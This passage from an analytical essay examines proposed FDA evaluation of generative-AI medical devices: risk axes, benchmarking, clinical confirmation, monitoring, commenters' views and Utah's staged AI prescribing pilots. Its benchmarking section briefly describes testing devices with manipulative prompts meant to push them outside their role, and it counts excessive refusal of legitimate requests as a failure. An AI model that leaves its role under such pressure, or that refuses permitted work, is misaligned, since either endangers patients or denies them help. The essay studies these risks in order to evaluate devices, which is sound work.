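The agency would judge the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

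1. The function gives information without directing any action, such as a risk score for a future heart attack.
2. It gives information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. A device that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would pose less risk than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Information alone can also be high-risk, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples of advice on adjusting insulin and on whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk rating. Sending every patient to hospital would also count as a harm.

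The grid resembles the one in the FDA's seven steps for drug studies, which combines model influence with decision consequence. Like those steps, it contains no numbers. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how much evidence it might expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing medical device classes.

### An exam, then real cases

The evaluation would have two stages. The first, *device benchmarking*, corresponds roughly to a doctor's exams. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

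| Group | What evaluators would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the device's role; admitting uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations; communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and rewordings; performance for different groups of patients |
| Taking action | Planning and carrying out tasks with several steps |

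For the second safety element, evaluators would try to push the device outside its role with manipulative prompts and long conversations. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests. Manufacturers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. Whoever scored the answers, whether people or a language model, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA recognises that developers may have trained on public benchmarks. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether independent organisations could run some of the tests and maintain the data.

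The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, is meant to show how the device performs in real clinical use. The FDA describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on stored inputs from real patients.
2. The device runs in shadow mode during live care.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
5. The manufacturer runs a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

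The letter team's validation is an example of the first form. The third form could overstate performance, as the simulated patients did in the Oxford trial, because actors who have learned a script may describe their symptoms more completely than real patients would.

Many of these devices will answer questions that have no single correct answer. The FDA suggests comparing their answers with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a *median clinician*, one who does better than half of the others. The choice could decide whether a device passes. Suppose five clinicians, reading alone, miss 2%, 4%, 8%, 10% and 15% of the bleeds that a panel finds. The median clinician misses 8%, so a model that misses 7% does better than that clinician but still exceeds the letter team's limit of 5%.

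The median clinician is a sensible comparison if an ordinary doctor would otherwise do the job. It is a poor one for the letter study, because the limit there depends on how the bleeding rate will be used, not on how well doctors usually read. The FDA concedes that these studies may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how manufacturers should choose the sample size.

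### Less certainty before release

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such devices for FDA review, has argued since 2024 that the agency should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which the agency is now considering. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the device. Monitoring covers the versions actually in use and the patients they are used on, and Innolitics expects any serious manufacturer to do it anyway. The consultancy's clients would save money, but its argument is good for devices whose inputs nobody can predict.

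The drawback is that people rely on a worse device until someone notices. Suppose the letter reader were a device that warned doctors about patients who had bled, and the FDA accepted a test in which it missed none of 29 bleeds, instead of none of 59. The smaller test can rule out a miss rate of 10% but not 5%. A model that misses 8% of bleeds would have about a 9% chance of passing it, compared with 0.7% for the larger test.

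If that model were used on 10,000 letters a month, it would miss about 30 more bleeds a month than a model at the 5% limit. If clinicians reread 1,500 "no" letters a month, with the alarm level set at 15 missed bleeds, they would have only about an even chance of noticing the extra misses in any given month. The smaller test would give a one-time saving of about 50 hours of reading. Whether that saving is worth the risk depends on what happens to a patient whose doctor gets no warning.

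Monitoring is also harder when another company controls the model. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information, such as where the training data came from, how the model tends to fail in health care, and whether the developer will announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents. They would still have to prove that their own devices work.

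Such a file could supply the kind of information the letter team lacks about training data and unannounced changes. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to take part, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

### What the commenters want

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all contributed.

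The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but opposes broad claims of "competency", which could imply that a device has general, humanlike ability. The Chamber, a business federation, wants manufacturers to test specific tasks under defined conditions, such as collecting relevant information from a patient or recognising when to escalate. It also wants objective criteria for placing a device on the grid. Otherwise, two companies might rate similar devices differently, or design their products to fall just below a boundary.

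The Chamber and the FDA also differ about devices that patients use directly. The FDA is considering whether to treat these as riskier, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber argues that the risk rating should depend on what happens between the output and any medical action. A tool that suggests questions for a patient's next appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose today. The distinction is fair, but the Oxford trial supports the FDA's concern, because its participants chose among the models' suggestions little better than at random.

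Provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telemedicine group, also wants manufacturers to be accountable, and supports predetermined change control plans and joint federal and state test programmes (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Chevon Rariy, a physician who advises the FDA on digital health, told Craven that it was unrealistic to ask overworked clinicians to audit every output.

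But developers can't do all of this alone. They can test their models far more thoroughly than a hospital can, but they don't have the hospital's letters or nurses. To find out how many bleeds a device misses at a particular hospital, a developer would need access to that hospital's records and clinicians to read them. If the developer were made responsible, it would pay for that work, but the hospital would still have to take part.

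Some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the FDA regulates devices, but the states license doctors.

### Supervision in stages

Utah has already tried something like a trainee's supervised practice. Becker's Hospital Review describes the latest programme in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). Since 5 October, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision becomes lighter as the number of patients grows:

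| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The letter team's formulas for missed bleeds give the error rates that these thresholds can rule out. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 2,000 would have only a 22% chance of appearing among the first 500. These limits assume that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the physician notices every error. Some errors, such as one that causes a reaction two weeks later, would not be visible in the prescription.

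For mild acne creams, that may be enough. But the thresholds count all patients together, so they can be met with very few patients of a particular kind. Doctors avoid some acne creams in pregnancy, and if 2% of the patients were pregnant, the first 100 would include about two. A supervisor can ask a trainee doctor how they would treat a pregnant patient and learn something from the answer. The pilot's physician could likewise test the AI on invented cases, although good answers to those would be weaker evidence than good decisions about real patients.

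An earlier programme in Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic recommend renewals of nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions, and the state planned to phase out physicians' review of each case. The state's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension, according to JBizNews' *AI doctors should be licensed. Here's a framework to do that*. Staged supervision needs someone with the authority to halt the programme, but the board learned of the pilot only after it had started.

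### Do exams tell us as much about models?

A medical exam covers a tiny part of what a doctor will do, but it is still informative, partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. If two abilities have a correlation of *r*, people who score one standard deviation above average on the first will score, on average, *r* standard deviations above average on the second. Differences in the first ability account for *r*² of the variation in the second, which is 49% when *r* is 0.7 but only 9% when *r* is 0.3. An exam therefore gives useful information about untested tasks only if the correlations are fairly high.

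Ability scales such as ADeLe's predict language models' average success on new benchmarks fairly well, which suggests that performance on different tasks is correlated enough to be useful. But a model can be good at one task and bad at another that seems just as easy. For example, the models that filled in a heart registry recorded medicines accurately but usually got arrival times wrong.

Examiners also leave out whatever they can take for granted. Medical candidates have had years of similar training and a lifetime of ordinary experience, so nobody tests whether they know that a bleed in 2019 can't have happened during a hospital stay in 2025. A model might make this kind of mistake and still pass the exam. Benchmark designers would have to guess which ordinary abilities a model might lack.

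Models also differ from doctors in that a supplier can replace a model soon after it passes an assessment, so the model in use may not be the one that was assessed. A doctor who is unsure can ask a colleague, while the registry models rarely declined to answer.

In one respect, though, exams work better for models than for doctors. A model can work through 3,000 simulated emergencies in a few hours and repeat them after every update, which no doctor could do. If it recognised all 3,000, evaluators could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand emergencies like those in the test. The letters contain too few bleeds inside the skull to support a result like that. However, the simulated result might not apply to real emergencies, which patients may describe less clearly than the people who invent the test cases.

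### Does the context of use come back?

A supporter of the competency approach can accept all these objections and reply that benchmarking is only the first stage. If a model passes an exam but misreads dates, clinical confirmation should reveal the problem, just as supervised practice reveals that a trainee with good marks can't manage a busy ward. This reply is partly right, because testing a model on a random sample of real cases doesn't rely on skill at one task predicting skill at another, and it can reveal errors that no examiner thought of.

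But to draw that sample, someone has to decide which patients it should represent, who will use the device, and what they will do with the answer. Those decisions amount to a context of use. Manufacturers would also choose the elements of benchmarking and the level of evidence according to the device's intended use and risk. The FDA's version of the competency approach therefore keeps assessment by use and adds an exam. The Chamber's request for tests of specific tasks is closer to the FDA's position than the argument about the word "competency" suggests.

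The FDA's other work also deals with particular uses. FDA Law Blog (2026) reports that the agency plans draft guidance on what evidence to provide for conversational devices for mental disorders. According to Innolitics, an UpDoc device that the FDA cleared in December 2025 uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. Utah's pilot of Nolla's system is similarly limited to acne, and few people would take success there as permission for the system to treat asthma.

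Patel and Blumenthal want a broader approach that treats clinical AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". A certificate might then cover tasks on which nobody had tested the tool. This would save far more work than the FDA's approach, but it would rely much more on the assumption that a tool that does well on some tasks will also do well on others.

An assistant that answers any medical question falls between these positions. Its context of use could be all the conversations that patients have with it. Once it is running in shadow mode or under supervision, clinicians can review a random sample of those conversations. They could estimate how often the assistant gives bad advice overall but would learn little about rare topics. If one conversation in 500 concerned a dangerous combination of drugs, a sample of 1,500 would include about three. For such topics,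 evaluators would have to rely mostly on the exam.

Regulators could measure how far they can rely on the benchmark by comparing each device's benchmark result with its results from real cases. If devices that recognised emergencies well in the benchmark also did so in practice, across many devices and hospitals, regulators would have a reason to ask the next manufacturer for less confirmation from real cases. Medical schools can draw on generations of graduates to judge what their exams predict, but regulators would have to build up that record for AI devices and keep checking it as the models changed.
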